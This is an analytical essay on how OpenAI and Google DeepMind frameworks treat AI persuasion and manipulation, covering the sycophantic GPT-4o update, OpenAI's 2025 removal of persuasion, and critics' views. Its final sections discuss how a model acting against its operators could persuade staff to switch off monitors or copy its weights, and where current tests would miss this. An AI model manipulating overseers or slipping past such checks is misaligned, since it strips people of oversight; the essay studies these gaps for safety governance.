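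OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored and it becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up data probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

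Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about harm by malicious users. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of release decisions. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that this was a mistake. It changed the model's default instructions that night and started withdrawing the update the next day.

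The explanation of what caused the episode comes from OpenAI, which did not publish a count of the people the update harmed. The episode fairly clearly involved neither misuse nor a jump in capability, since users were not breaking any rule and OpenAI had set out to improve the model's personality. The Preparedness Framework did not come into play because both versions called for new tests when a model's capability changed, and the 2025 version covered incremental updates only if they brought unexpectedly significant increases in capability. The update would probably still have gone out if OpenAI had kept the persuasion category for another month, because GPT-4o already had a Medium rating and nothing about the update suggested that it made the model argue better.

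OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even where the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. A developer can therefore commit to holding back a product over a model's behaviour without making that behaviour a tracked category. However, the commitment was much looser than a capability threshold, because OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would be enough to block a launch.

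### What ordinary conversations contain

The GPT-4o update was an unusual failure that OpenAI corrected within days. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related behaviour in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, with a tool that let them study patterns without reading individual users' messages. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

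They looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgements with the model's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. They mostly measured the potential for these harms, because a transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or do. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort reality, which was severe in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in those about health and wellness, which would include the conversation with the patient whose operation was cancelled.

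The model often caused harm by agreeing with users. In some conversations it confirmed their elaborate stories of persecution or their claims to a grand spiritual identity. In others it told users that someone they knew was "toxic" or "narcissistic" and prescribed what to do about the relationship. Some users had evidently acted on conspiracy theories the model had endorsed, and some regretted sending personal messages it had written for them.

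These figures do not measure manipulation as such. A user who asks for a script and sends it word for word has received what they asked for, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to somebody is not always harmful. The researchers could not explain why moderate and severe cases became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase might reflect changes in the models, in the people who chose to give feedback, or in how much users trusted the chatbot.

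The researchers found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. They also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training in place of a human judge. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more harmful response higher. In April 2025, OpenAI had relied on similar approval from trial users, who liked the flattering model. Asking users whether they are happy with a model is therefore a bad way to find out whether it is misleading them, and training on their answers may make the problem worse.

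Measuring how often a model behaves badly is not enough either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or actions.

### How the frameworks divide the problem

In 2023, OpenAI defined its persuasion category by capability but included deception and social engineering, so the sample tests in its mock scorecard covered several different dangers. Besides the tests of political opinion, one would check whether the model could write a phishing email that got employees to hand over their login details. In another, ChatGPT would be instructed to hide backdoors in the code it wrote, and testers would see whether any employee ran it. A third would check whether the model could persuade employees to copy its weights (the files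 that make up the trained model) to a new location, which matters most if a model might act against its operators.

The scorecard's count of users who turned to the model for political persuasion is evidence of misuse, which nobody can collect before a model is released. The framework also did not explain how to combine this count with the other evidence. If the model wrote very persuasive articles but hardly anyone used it for politics, the low count might seem to justify a lower rating, even though the model would be just as capable. Because the whole category had a single score, a reader could not tell whether Medium meant that the model wrote persuasively, was good at conning people or was popular with campaigns.

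When OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, it did not replace the capability rating, but it kept the other two approaches. Its rules for customers and its investigations deal with misuse, and its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, deals with behaviour. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, but it also admits that they do not yet fully comply with the document. The earlier GPT-4o update was sycophantic even though the *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy.

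Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattack. It defines misuse as the risk that "threat actors" will use a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, whether Google DeepMind released the model or they stole it. The test for the category is a level of capability, which makes sense as a way of predicting misuse. The safeguards that follow include account moderation, user verification and detection of attempts to get round refusals.

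A second part of the framework covers misaligned models that could escape oversight and undermine human control. An update like the one OpenAI withdrew would fall under neither part, because it involved no threat actor and no attempt to escape control. Google DeepMind considers propensities when it identifies risks, and some of the safeguards it lists, such as further safety training, could reduce sycophancy. But the framework would require neither for a model that was too agreeable, unless the model had also reached the manipulation level.

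### Answers to the wrong question

Suppose a regulator asks a developer whether its new model could talk patients out of necessary treatment, and the developer replies that its usage rules forbid medical fraud. Even if the developer enforces this rule, the reply does not answer the question. A ban affects what some customers do with a model, not the model's abilities. It does not stop a thief who has copied the model, and it affects a dishonest customer only after somebody catches him. The developer might still have a good case for not measuring the ability, because it detects fraud quickly or because the harm is too small for a safety framework. But it would need evidence about detection or harm, which the rule does not provide.

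The reverse mistake is to answer a question about misuse with a capability score. If the regulator asks whether fraudsters are using the model and the developer replies that it tested below the threshold, the patient has no reason to feel safer, because the fraudster with the imaginary clinic never needed a model that crossed the threshold. It would also be a mistake to make the model worse at persuasion for everybody because of his crimes, since the same skill could help the patient's doctor explain why the operation is worth having.

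Neither capability tests nor usage rules would help with a model trained to please. The model could score low on persuasion, and every customer could follow the rules, but it could still keep agreeing with frightened people.

The three kinds of evidence also become available at different times. A developer can test capability before release and again when a model becomes substantially more able. It has to test behaviour before every update, including those it considers minor changes of tone, as OpenAI concluded after April 2025. Evidence of misuse comes only after customers have the model. If a framework is to stop a launch because of misuse, the developer has to forecast that misuse from the model's capability, the strength of its refusals and what people did with earlier models.

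## Deciding whether persuasion qualifies: OpenAI's criteria and the 2025 removal

A developer that knows what it would assess must still decide whether the risk belongs in its framework. In 2023, OpenAI listed its risk categories without stating its criteria for including them. In 2025, it published criteria and decided that persuasion did not meet them.

In February 2025, in an update for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) promised a revised framework later that year, with refinements to its risk thresholds and mitigation strategies. The same month, it wrote in the deep research system card that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. On 15 April it removed persuasion as a category, although the two documents could have suggested that it would improve the test instead.

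### The five criteria

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of ability that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
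- **Net new.** Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome using the tools of about 2021, at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker, or for the same cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is bound to follow because nobody has a feasible way to put things right.

OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed these criteria. It calls its assessment "holistic" and draws on its own research and on advice from academics, industry bodies and government. It does not promise to publish its assessment of any particular risk, so outsiders can apply the criteria themselves but cannot check how OpenAI applied them.

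### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI explains the removal in a single paragraph. It says its *Model Spec* prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, that it continues to study the persuasive and relational abilities of its models, and that it investigates misuse. It also argues that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It contributes by sitting on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops standards for recording where media came from, and by supporting bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Finally, it says the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

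OpenAI does not say which criterion persuasion fails. It gave more specific reasons for its other changes:

| Risk area | Status since April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Tracked Category | It is a distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and it has its own tests. |
| Long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication | Research Categories | Their threat models are not mature enough for tracking but justify more research. |
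| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Its risks do not fit the criteria. |

OpenAI refers to "criteria" in the plural when it rejects persuasion, so persuasion could fail any of the five. Severity is a natural guess because OpenAI mentions its definition of severe harm just before the rejection.

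OpenAI's severity criterion became only slightly stricter in 2025, so it probably does not explain why persuasion was removed. The 2025 definition keeps the dollar figure from 2023 and replaces harm to "many" people with harm to "thousands". A disaster that killed three hundred people might have counted under the old wording but would not count now. However, OpenAI's High and Critical persuasion levels described much larger harms, such as swinging national elections and controlling whole countries. Anyone who thought in 2023 that such a model could cause a catastrophe has little reason to think otherwise under the new definition.

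Two explanations are better, and both may be true. One is that the other criteria excluded persuasion, since OpenAI's change log presents the list of five as new. The other is that persuasion had never clearly met the definition. OpenAI had described what a highly persuasive model could do to elections without showing the deaths or financial losses that would result. On that reading, the 2025 revision enforced a definition OpenAI had already adopted. OpenAI has not given this reason, though it would be a respectable one.

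### Is there a pathway, and can anyone measure it?

Plausibility is probably the easiest criterion for persuasion to meet, because the pathway to harm only has to be identifiable. For example, suppose a party leader who wants a war is slightly behind in a national election. His supporters could have a model talk privately with several million undecided voters, giving each one the argument most likely to persuade them. He could then win narrowly and start a war that kills thousands of people.

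The objection is that this pathway, unlike the spread of a pathogen, depends on too many people's choices. Voters may ignore the model, the other party may have one too, and parliament may refuse to fund the war. Even if the war happened, nobody could confidently attribute the deaths to the model.

But OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, whose pathway to harm is equally loose. It describes the danger as a rapid acceleration in AI abilities that "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", without saying who would be hurt or how. If that counts as a causal pathway, the election story should too. OpenAI could reply that self-improvement threatens its ability to notice and control every other risk, which ordinary political persuasion does not. A model that could persuade its operators to stop supervising it would be a closer parallel to self-improvement.

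Measurability is harder to establish. The test has to track the potential for severe harm closely, but OpenAI's tests recorded survey answers, grades for Reddit replies and payments by a simulated victim, none of which shows whether a model could swing an election. Persuasion may also have been impractical to test often enough. In 2025 OpenAI wanted automated tests that it could rerun as it released models more often, whereas its most careful persuasion study, on GPT-4o's voice, had needed thousands of volunteers. OpenAI does not make this connection, so it is only a guess.

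Persuasion is in one respect easier to test than biological weapons, because testers can observe whether volunteers change their minds about a real question but cannot let a novice release a pathogen. The difficulty is predicting from those volunteers how persuasion would affect a whole country.

Poor measurability alone cannot explain why OpenAI removed persuasion, even if persuasion fails that criterion. OpenAI created Research Categories partly for abilities that need more research before they can be measured rigorously, and it put nuclear weapons there despite the obstacles to studying them. A risk that failed only because the tests were poor would belong there too.

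### Counting a stolen election in deaths and dollars

Of OpenAI's criteria, severity depends most on how the company chose to define harm. Suppose a manipulated election brings in a government whose policies reduce the output of a $4 trillion economy by 1% a year for five years. The loss would be $200 billion, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A country with a $40 billion economy would have to lose its entire output for five years to reach the same figure. Measuring harm in dollars therefore makes a stolen election more likely to qualify as severe in a country with a large economy.

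The calculation would also make a fair election a catastrophe if the elected government reduced output by 1%, which nobody would call it. If a manipulated election brought in a competent government, the economy might grow faster, and by this measure the manipulation would count as beneficial. The main harm of a manipulated election is that voters do not get the government they would have chosen for themselves, and that harm has no obvious monetary value.

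A framework could count political harm directly. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues included severe disruption of the social and political order in their definition of extreme risk. OpenAI later counted political harm to some extent in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, which lists election interference and the undermining of democratic processes under harmful manipulation without converting either into deaths or dollars.

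OpenAI still has a good case for counting only deaths and economic damage. People who disagree about politics can usually agree on how many people died. To count damage to democracy, OpenAI would have to decide which elections somebody had damaged and how badly, in countries whose governments regulate it. That is a lot of political judgement for a company, and critics would suspect it of favouring whichever side was better for its business. A vaguer definition would also include many more risks.

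Persuasion that weakens a state, however, can reach OpenAI's severity threshold without any judgement about elections. Suppose that during an epidemic a propaganda campaign persuades a million people to refuse a vaccine that would have protected them. If all of them catch the disease and it kills one in 200, 5,000 people die. The numbers are invented and the assumption that everyone catches the disease is pessimistic, but the criterion requires only one plausible threat model. Persuasion therefore seems to meet the severity criterion, though only narrowly. The best reply is that many people have refused vaccines without AI, but that is an objection about novelty.

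### New, or only cheaper

An outcome can qualify as "net new" if it is a new kind of event, or if it would have been impossible at that scale, for that cost, or for that kind of attacker. Persuasion would clearly fail the first test, because people have stolen elections, started wars and spread lies about medicine for centuries, but it could pass the second.

Paying people $20 an hour to hold ten-minute conversations with five million voters would cost about $17 million and require more than 2,000 full-time staff for ten weeks. A national party in a rich country could manage that without AI, but a group of twenty extremists could not. If a model can hold each conversation for one cent, the group needs only $50,000, so the outcome is new for them but not for the party. Whether persuasion meets this criterion therefore depends on which attacker OpenAI has in mind, and OpenAI published no threat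 model for persuasion in 2025 that would settle this.

However, if every campaign used the same model, their messages might largely cancel out, and the advantage from lower costs would be temporary. This is the strongest argument that persuasion is not net new in a way that matters.

OpenAI does treat lower costs and greater scale as reasons for concern about cyberattacks, though. A model reaches its High cybersecurity threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, and OpenAI describes the risk partly as more attacks of existing kinds. In 2023 it had much the same worry about persuasion, that a model could make an existing activity almost free. The best defence of treating the two differently is that a break-in succeeds without the victim's consent, and break-ins do not offset one another as opposing messages can.

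### Harm that people can undo

Of the five criteria, the fifth most plausibly excludes persuasion. Public opinion usually changes slowly, journalists and rivals have time to reply, and voters can remove a government at the next election. OpenAI's own evidence supports this, since almost none of the effect of GPT-4o's voice on political preferences remained after a week. OpenAI can also close a propagandist's account, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it has been released.

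Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, could find no technical ground for the exclusion other than this criterion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he agreed that a harm can reasonably be left out if people can deal with it, even imperfectly, after it starts. But he objected that people have to want to reverse a harm, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that there was nothing to reverse. It might even persuade its evaluators that it was not especially persuasive.

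His argument is strong for a model at OpenAI's old Critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, but much weaker for a model that writes slightly better arguments than people do. Less extreme persuasion can also have effects that are hard to undo. A government that won an election through manipulation could pack the courts, close newspapers or change the voting rules before the next one.

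Whether persuasion qualifies also depends on which outcome OpenAI judges. A voter's new opinion is reversible, but if that opinion helps to start a war, the deaths are immediate and permanent. For biological weapons, OpenAI judges the attack, not the months of laboratory work before it. If it also judged persuasion by its final result, persuasion might well pass. The counterargument is that a political campaign is largely public, so other people have many chances to interrupt it before the final result, whereas a secret laboratory may give them none.

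Overall, I would not call the exclusion arbitrary, but it is an odd fit with OpenAI's treatment of its other categories.

The case for leaving persuasion out was strongest for the models of April 2025, which were roughly as persuasive as good human writers. It would be much weaker for a model near the old Critical level, and OpenAI did not say how it would know if a model was approaching that level.

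### Problems that one company cannot solve

OpenAI's argument about systemic solutions is separate from the five criteria, none of which concerns who is best placed to fix a problem. The argument has some merit, because a propagandist refused by OpenAI's model can use another company's model or hire a writer, while someone trying to build a biological weapon may have no other source of help. OpenAI's safeguards would therefore achieve less against propaganda.

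However, OpenAI does not disqualify other risks for needing outside help. In its guidelines for a model at the Critical biological threshold, it plans to halt development and contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness. At the High cybersecurity threshold, it plans to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence. It also has its own tests and thresholds for both risks.

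Mowshowitz agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society and that others at OpenAI should handle the Medium-level risks. But he thought the company should still watch for the higher levels, because society could not cope with a model that convinced almost anyone of almost anything, even with advance warning. The need for a social response may be a reason to keep testing, since governments and election officials would want to know how persuasive the models were becoming.

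### What persuasion lost besides its thresholds

OpenAI could have moved persuasion to the Research Categories, as it did with nuclear weapons. An ability can go there without meeting the five criteria if it could still cause or contribute to severe harm. Because OpenAI left persuasion off this list too, the framework doesn't require the company to keep working on threat models and tests for it, or to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group also doesn't have to review persuasion research periodically and consider whether the framework should change.

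OpenAI still covers parts of the old persuasion category under other names. Its description of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering where an attack requires it, and its description of undermining safeguards includes deception. Both concern a model that deceives people in the course of some other harmful task. Neither covers changing a population's political beliefs, which was the centre of the 2023 category.

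The second loss is that OpenAI no longer has to publish anything about persuasion, because its promise to disclose test results covers only the Tracked Categories. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would continue to publish its Preparedness findings with each frontier model release, but those findings no longer include persuasion results, which OpenAI may still publish if it wants to.

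The change also affects employees, who can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on a model's capability levels, and can report breaches of the framework. With persuasion outside the framework, the advisory group does not have to receive persuasion results, and employees cannot report a failure to test for persuasion as a breach.

### The public response

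Goldman and Kahn reported the day after the change that OpenAI would stop assessing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. This is a reasonable account of the practical effect. Formally, OpenAI gave up the obligation to test, and it said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities.

Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy and governance at RAND Europe, said OpenAI appeared to be moving responsibility for persuasion either to society and regulators or to its own guidelines and usage restrictions. He did not condemn the change, and said AI's persuasive abilities were "still a contested issue" in areas such as politics.

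Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, was more critical. She said the decision ignored context, because persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Her objection is to the definition of severe harm. It would be terrible for a chatbot to persuade one child to hurt himself, but OpenAI reserves the framework for harms on a much larger scale and leaves the rest to its other safety work. To answer OpenAI, a critic would have to show either that this other work is inadequate or that the individual harms together reach that scale.

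Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI who founded an organisation to fight AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception when models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. There is little direct evidence for that motive. No published persuasion rating had been high enough to block a release under the framework. OpenAI's first explanation for keeping deep research out of its API did appear to involve persuasion, but the company later said the two were unrelated. Still, removing the category let OpenAI spend less on tests and ruled out a High persuasion rating later.

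Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried about a trend of companies deprioritising risks just as their models get closer to posing them. Persuasion fits her description only partly. Scores on the Reddit test rose between GPT-4o and deep research, but OpenAI rated both models Medium, and nobody had a good way to tell how far either was from High.

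Some critics of the new framework were concerned about changes other than the removal of persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, but he was glad overall to see the framework updated. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus both warned of a race to the bottom, and Marcus pointed to the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model.

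An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the removal, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said that the risk was difficult to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of a chemical attack or a cyberattack. Persuasion is ambivalent because it can also correct false beliefs. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

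The blog AI Lab Watch, which follows the safety practices of AI companies, published one of the more favourable reviews. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger judged that OpenAI was now thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together. Under the old plan, OpenAI would retest a model with its safeguards on and treat a lower score as evidence of safety. The blogger thought this deeply confused, because safeguards that work against simple questions can still fail against a user determined to get round them. In 2025 OpenAI began asking whether the safeguards would hold up against such a user.

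The blogger also thought that dropping persuasion "seems right", being not very worried about models changing people's views but somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. That position is coherent, and it supports narrowing the category rather than removing it. The blogger still considered the framework not much of a commitment, because OpenAI never says how much assurance is enough, and noted that the promise to publish results does not cover even the Research Categories. The blogger also reported that OpenAI had ignored its earlier commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models. If so, OpenAI had mostly not followed the requirement whose loss Adler regretted.

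Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed criticism of the removal. He had considered persuasion one of the best features of the 2023 framework because other companies' frameworks lacked it, and he wanted OpenAI to restore it at least as a Research Category. He argued that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems, and that OpenAI was treating persuasion as a mundane and reversible danger because it had been one so far.

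Mowshowitz and the anonymous researcher disagree largely about which models the framework is for. The researcher was describing the propaganda and scams of 2025, which companies can look for and stop, while Mowshowitz was describing a future model that might be far more persuasive than any person. In his view, the lack of a good test for such a model is a reason to develop one, and a Research Category would have committed OpenAI to doing that without letting an unreliable score block a launch.

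### OpenAI's later position and the 2026 rewrite

OpenAI does not appear to have answered these critics directly. Its closest response is in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published thirteen months after the removal. The framework states that many of the risks from harmful manipulation are "best addressed through system level mitigations, such as post-deployment monitoring", rather than through tests of the model before release.

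In 2025, OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria for inclusion. In 2026 it argued instead that monitoring customers works better than testing models, which could be true however severe the risk was. The newer argument is easier to evaluate because it can be tested against evidence of how well monitoring catches manipulation. OpenAI also said that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but was still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation. It had therefore not published an estimate that would show whether persuasion was severe enough for the Preparedness Framework.

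The *Frontier Governance Framework* did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which still excluded persuasion. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, which gave it a chance to reconsider removing persuasion. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), outside organisations will take part, which could give critics of the removal a way to raise the issue. But cybersecurity concerns prompted the revision, and OpenAI has not publicly suggested that persuasion will return.

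By early December 2026 OpenAI did not appear to have published a new version of its April 2025 framework, which it had linked to on 1 September when it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and stricter containment and monitoring of its models. OpenAI had also revised the *Model Spec*, one of the measures meant to replace the persuasion category. On 29 October it reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reported.

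The April 2025 version therefore still seems to be in force, and persuasion is neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category. OpenAI could bring persuasion back without completely rewriting the framework, because it says it reviews its Tracked Categories periodically and whenever it learns significant new information.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) mistakenly lists "harmful persuasion" among the framework's high-risk areas. The 2025 text contradicts this, as does the OpenAI post that the report covers, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which names biological, chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities but not persuasion. The mistake may come from the framework's 2023 version.

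## Checking for persuasion by a model that acts against its operators

OpenAI's reasons for removing persuasion mostly concerned people who misuse its models. The anonymous researcher who defended the removal to Goldman and Kahn thought terms of service could deal with malicious persuasion. Terms of service make sense against a customer who runs a propaganda campaign, because OpenAI can close the account, but they don't help if the model itself deceives an OpenAI engineer, since no customer has broken a rule.

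Critics who worry about loss of control have the deceived engineer in mind. Their argument, set out as premises, is:

1. A model that works against its operators may need people to do things that it cannot do itself, such as switching off a monitor or copying its files to another computer.
2. It would get people to do these things by persuading them, fairly or unfairly.
3. Its ability to persuade could improve from one version to the next before any version used it against the operators.
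4. A developer will see that improvement only if it runs a test that would register it.
5. A developer that tests persuasion only as misuse, or not at all, runs no such test.

If all five are true, a developer could overlook a model's growing ability to persuade until the model used it. This conclusion is only about detection, so someone can accept it and still doubt that a persuasive model could gain much power.

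A model acting against its operators may not need people's help, because one that is good enough at hacking could copy its own files. If it does need help, it will almost certainly use persuasion, which in the broad sense includes lies, threats and offers of money. The dispute is mainly about whether a test designed for misuse would miss this ability. A model's skill is the same whoever directs it, so a developer that finds its new model much better at persuading volunteers has also learned what the model might do unprompted.

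But a misuse test usually looks for a different result. A propagandist needs to move a great many people a little, while a model that wants its files copied may need only one employee, once. Suppose that 100 employees have the necessary access and that each has a 1% chance of giving in. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A model that persuaded 1% of the volunteers in a political experiment would look harmless.

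### The 2023 tests on OpenAI's own staff

In 2023, OpenAI described its tracked categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophic scenario it could reasonably envision. By that standard, an ability belongs on the list if disasters are likely to involve it, even if it does little damage directly. Persuasion clearly qualifies, because deceiving an employee could be one step towards stealing a model or carrying out a cyberattack. OpenAI expected its categories to interact, and it grouped some risks together partly to keep the list short.

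Deception and social engineering counted as persuasion. The mock scorecard included three tests on employees, using phishing emails, backdoored code and a request to copy the model's weights. In a fourth test, the model would submit subtly dangerous research proposals to a biology laboratory, and testers would count how many the laboratory approved.

The hypothetical results allow a small percentage of successes for phishing and the research proposals, and none for the other two tests. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but the 63% example suggests that a single copy of the weights in the wrong hands would be enough to cause harm.

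The weight-copying test had a counterpart in the autonomy category, which would have checked whether the model could break through any important layer of the defences around its weights. OpenAI had therefore planned to test both ways a model might get out, by hacking and with a person's help. This is good evidence that the 2023 persuasion category was meant to cover more than elections and scams.

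In practice, however, none of the persuasion results OpenAI published for GPT-4o and deep research came from tests on employees. The closest test was MakeMeSay, the codeword game, but its target was GPT-4o rather than a person.

OpenAI also did not say what rating a model would get if it convinced an engineer to copy the weights. The three lower levels compared the model with human persuasion, and Critical required a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Persuading one engineer does not clearly fit anywhere on that scale. On a literal reading, a model could have succeeded and still been rated Medium.

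The tests would also have been awkward to run. Employees who know about a test will be more suspicious than usual, so a realistic version would have to deceive staff about the security of the company's most valuable files. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails, which suggests that this is manageable. The backdoor test would show whether staff catch bad code, but not whether a model would ever plant it unasked, because a person tells ChatGPT to plant it.

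### Where the pieces went in 2025

When OpenAI removed the category, it did not drop everything in it. Some parts reappear inside the Research Categories.

| Part of the persuasion category in 2023 | Closest match since April 2025 | What the match covers |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | Long-range Autonomy | Tricking people where a long attack that no human directs requires it |
| Deception | Undermining Safeguards | Deception that weakens the safeguards on the model |
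| Getting staff to run backdoored code | Undermining Safeguards | Sabotage of safeguards, for example through weaknesses planted in their code |
| Getting staff to copy the weights | Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving and replicating, with no mention of help from people |
| Changing political beliefs | None | Nothing; OpenAI relies on usage rules and investigations |

OpenAI defines Long-range Autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realise one of its High threat models. The definition includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which covers much of what the critics want. For example, if a model breaks into a company by tricking its help desk, OpenAI's research on this category should take that deception into account.

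However, "when needed" lets a tester leave out social engineering by building a simulated network with no simulated staff. Even with staff included, testing the whole attack is a poor way to detect improvement in one ability. Suppose all the other steps together succeed 10% of the time, and a new model raises the success rate of the persuasion step from 20% to 60%. The full attack then succeeds 6% of the time, up from 2%. In 20 attempts, the tester should expect about one success, compared with none or one before, and would probably attribute the difference to chance.

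Undermining Safeguards improves on the old category in one way, because OpenAI defines it by a model's propensity as well as its ability. In 2023, OpenAI asked for evidence about what a model would do without instructions only when the model reached Critical. The new definition also covers collusion with the AI systems that oversee a model. But its stated example of deception leaves out persuasion that contains no lies. A model might correctly tell its supervisors that a monitor slows their research and raises many false alarms, while omitting the reasons for keeping it. The phrase "act to undermine safeguards" is broad enough to include this, but a researcher looking for deception could overlook it.

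The responses that OpenAI calls "potential" also depend on the Tracked Categories. If a model is High or Critical in any of them, then for Long-range Autonomy, OpenAI could require a report on its safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. For Undermining Safeguards, the argument that the safeguards are adequate would have to remain sound given whatever ability or propensity the researchers had found.

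OpenAI's cybersecurity category also has a gap. OpenAI warns that a model able to get around technical safeguards, such as monitoring or sandboxing (confining a program to a sealed-off environment), could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. A model that persuaded an employee to turn off the monitoring would produce the same result, but the warning mentions only technical safeguards.

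OpenAI could close this gap without changing its position on elections by making a model's ability to persuade OpenAI's own staff a Research Category. It uses these categories partly for abilities that cause no direct harm but could, as they advance, undermine the safeguards it relies on for other risks. Persuading staff fits that description at least as well as some of the categories already on the list. OpenAI does not ignore deceptive models, but critics have a good case that its present categories would be slow to reveal gradual improvement in its models' ability to persuade people.

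### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests and its stealth level

Google DeepMind tests for manipulation, but version 3.1 of its framework treats manipulation only as misuse and covers misalignment in a separate part that has its own test.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's Stealth and Situational Awareness level when those two abilities are strong enough that the company cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight mechanisms. The level is one of the Tracked Capability Levels that the company introduced in April 2026 for risks of significant harm, a step below severe.

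The definition does not mention persuasion. A model that openly persuades its supervisor to give it wider access has hidden nothing, and it may know little about its setting beyond what the supervisor told it. Persuading a supervisor could arguably count as circumventing oversight. But an evaluator who reads "stealth" in its ordinary sense will check whether the model can avoid monitors' attention, and may never test whether it can persuade the people who read the monitors' reports.

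The two parts also apply under different conditions. Once a model reaches the manipulation level, Google DeepMind requires measures against theft, but it requires safeguards on use only if it releases the model externally. Google's staff would encounter the model in internal use, where the manipulation part requires no such safeguards. The misalignment part covers internal uses that could enable severe harm, such as building security systems or automating AI research, but only once the model is past the stealth level. A model that is very manipulative but not very stealthy could therefore work alongside employees without triggering safeguards on its use under either part.

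Google DeepMind has considered one risk involving employees, that insiders will misuse a model at the manipulation level, and judges that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal with it. Access restrictions would also limit the damage a deceived employee could do. Background checks would help much less, because they look for dishonest employees, and an honest one can be fooled.

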